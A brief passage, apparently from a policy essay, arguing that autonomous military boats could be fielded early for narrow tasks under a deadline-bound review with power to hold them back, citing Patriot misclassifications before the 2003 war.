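Wartime officials could therefore field the boats early for a few narrow tasks, with a review that has a fixed deadline and enough people to meet it. The reviewers would also need the power to hold a boat back until someone answers their findings in writing. Without that power, a finding may change very little, as happened when tests of Patriot revealed misclassifications before the 2003 war.
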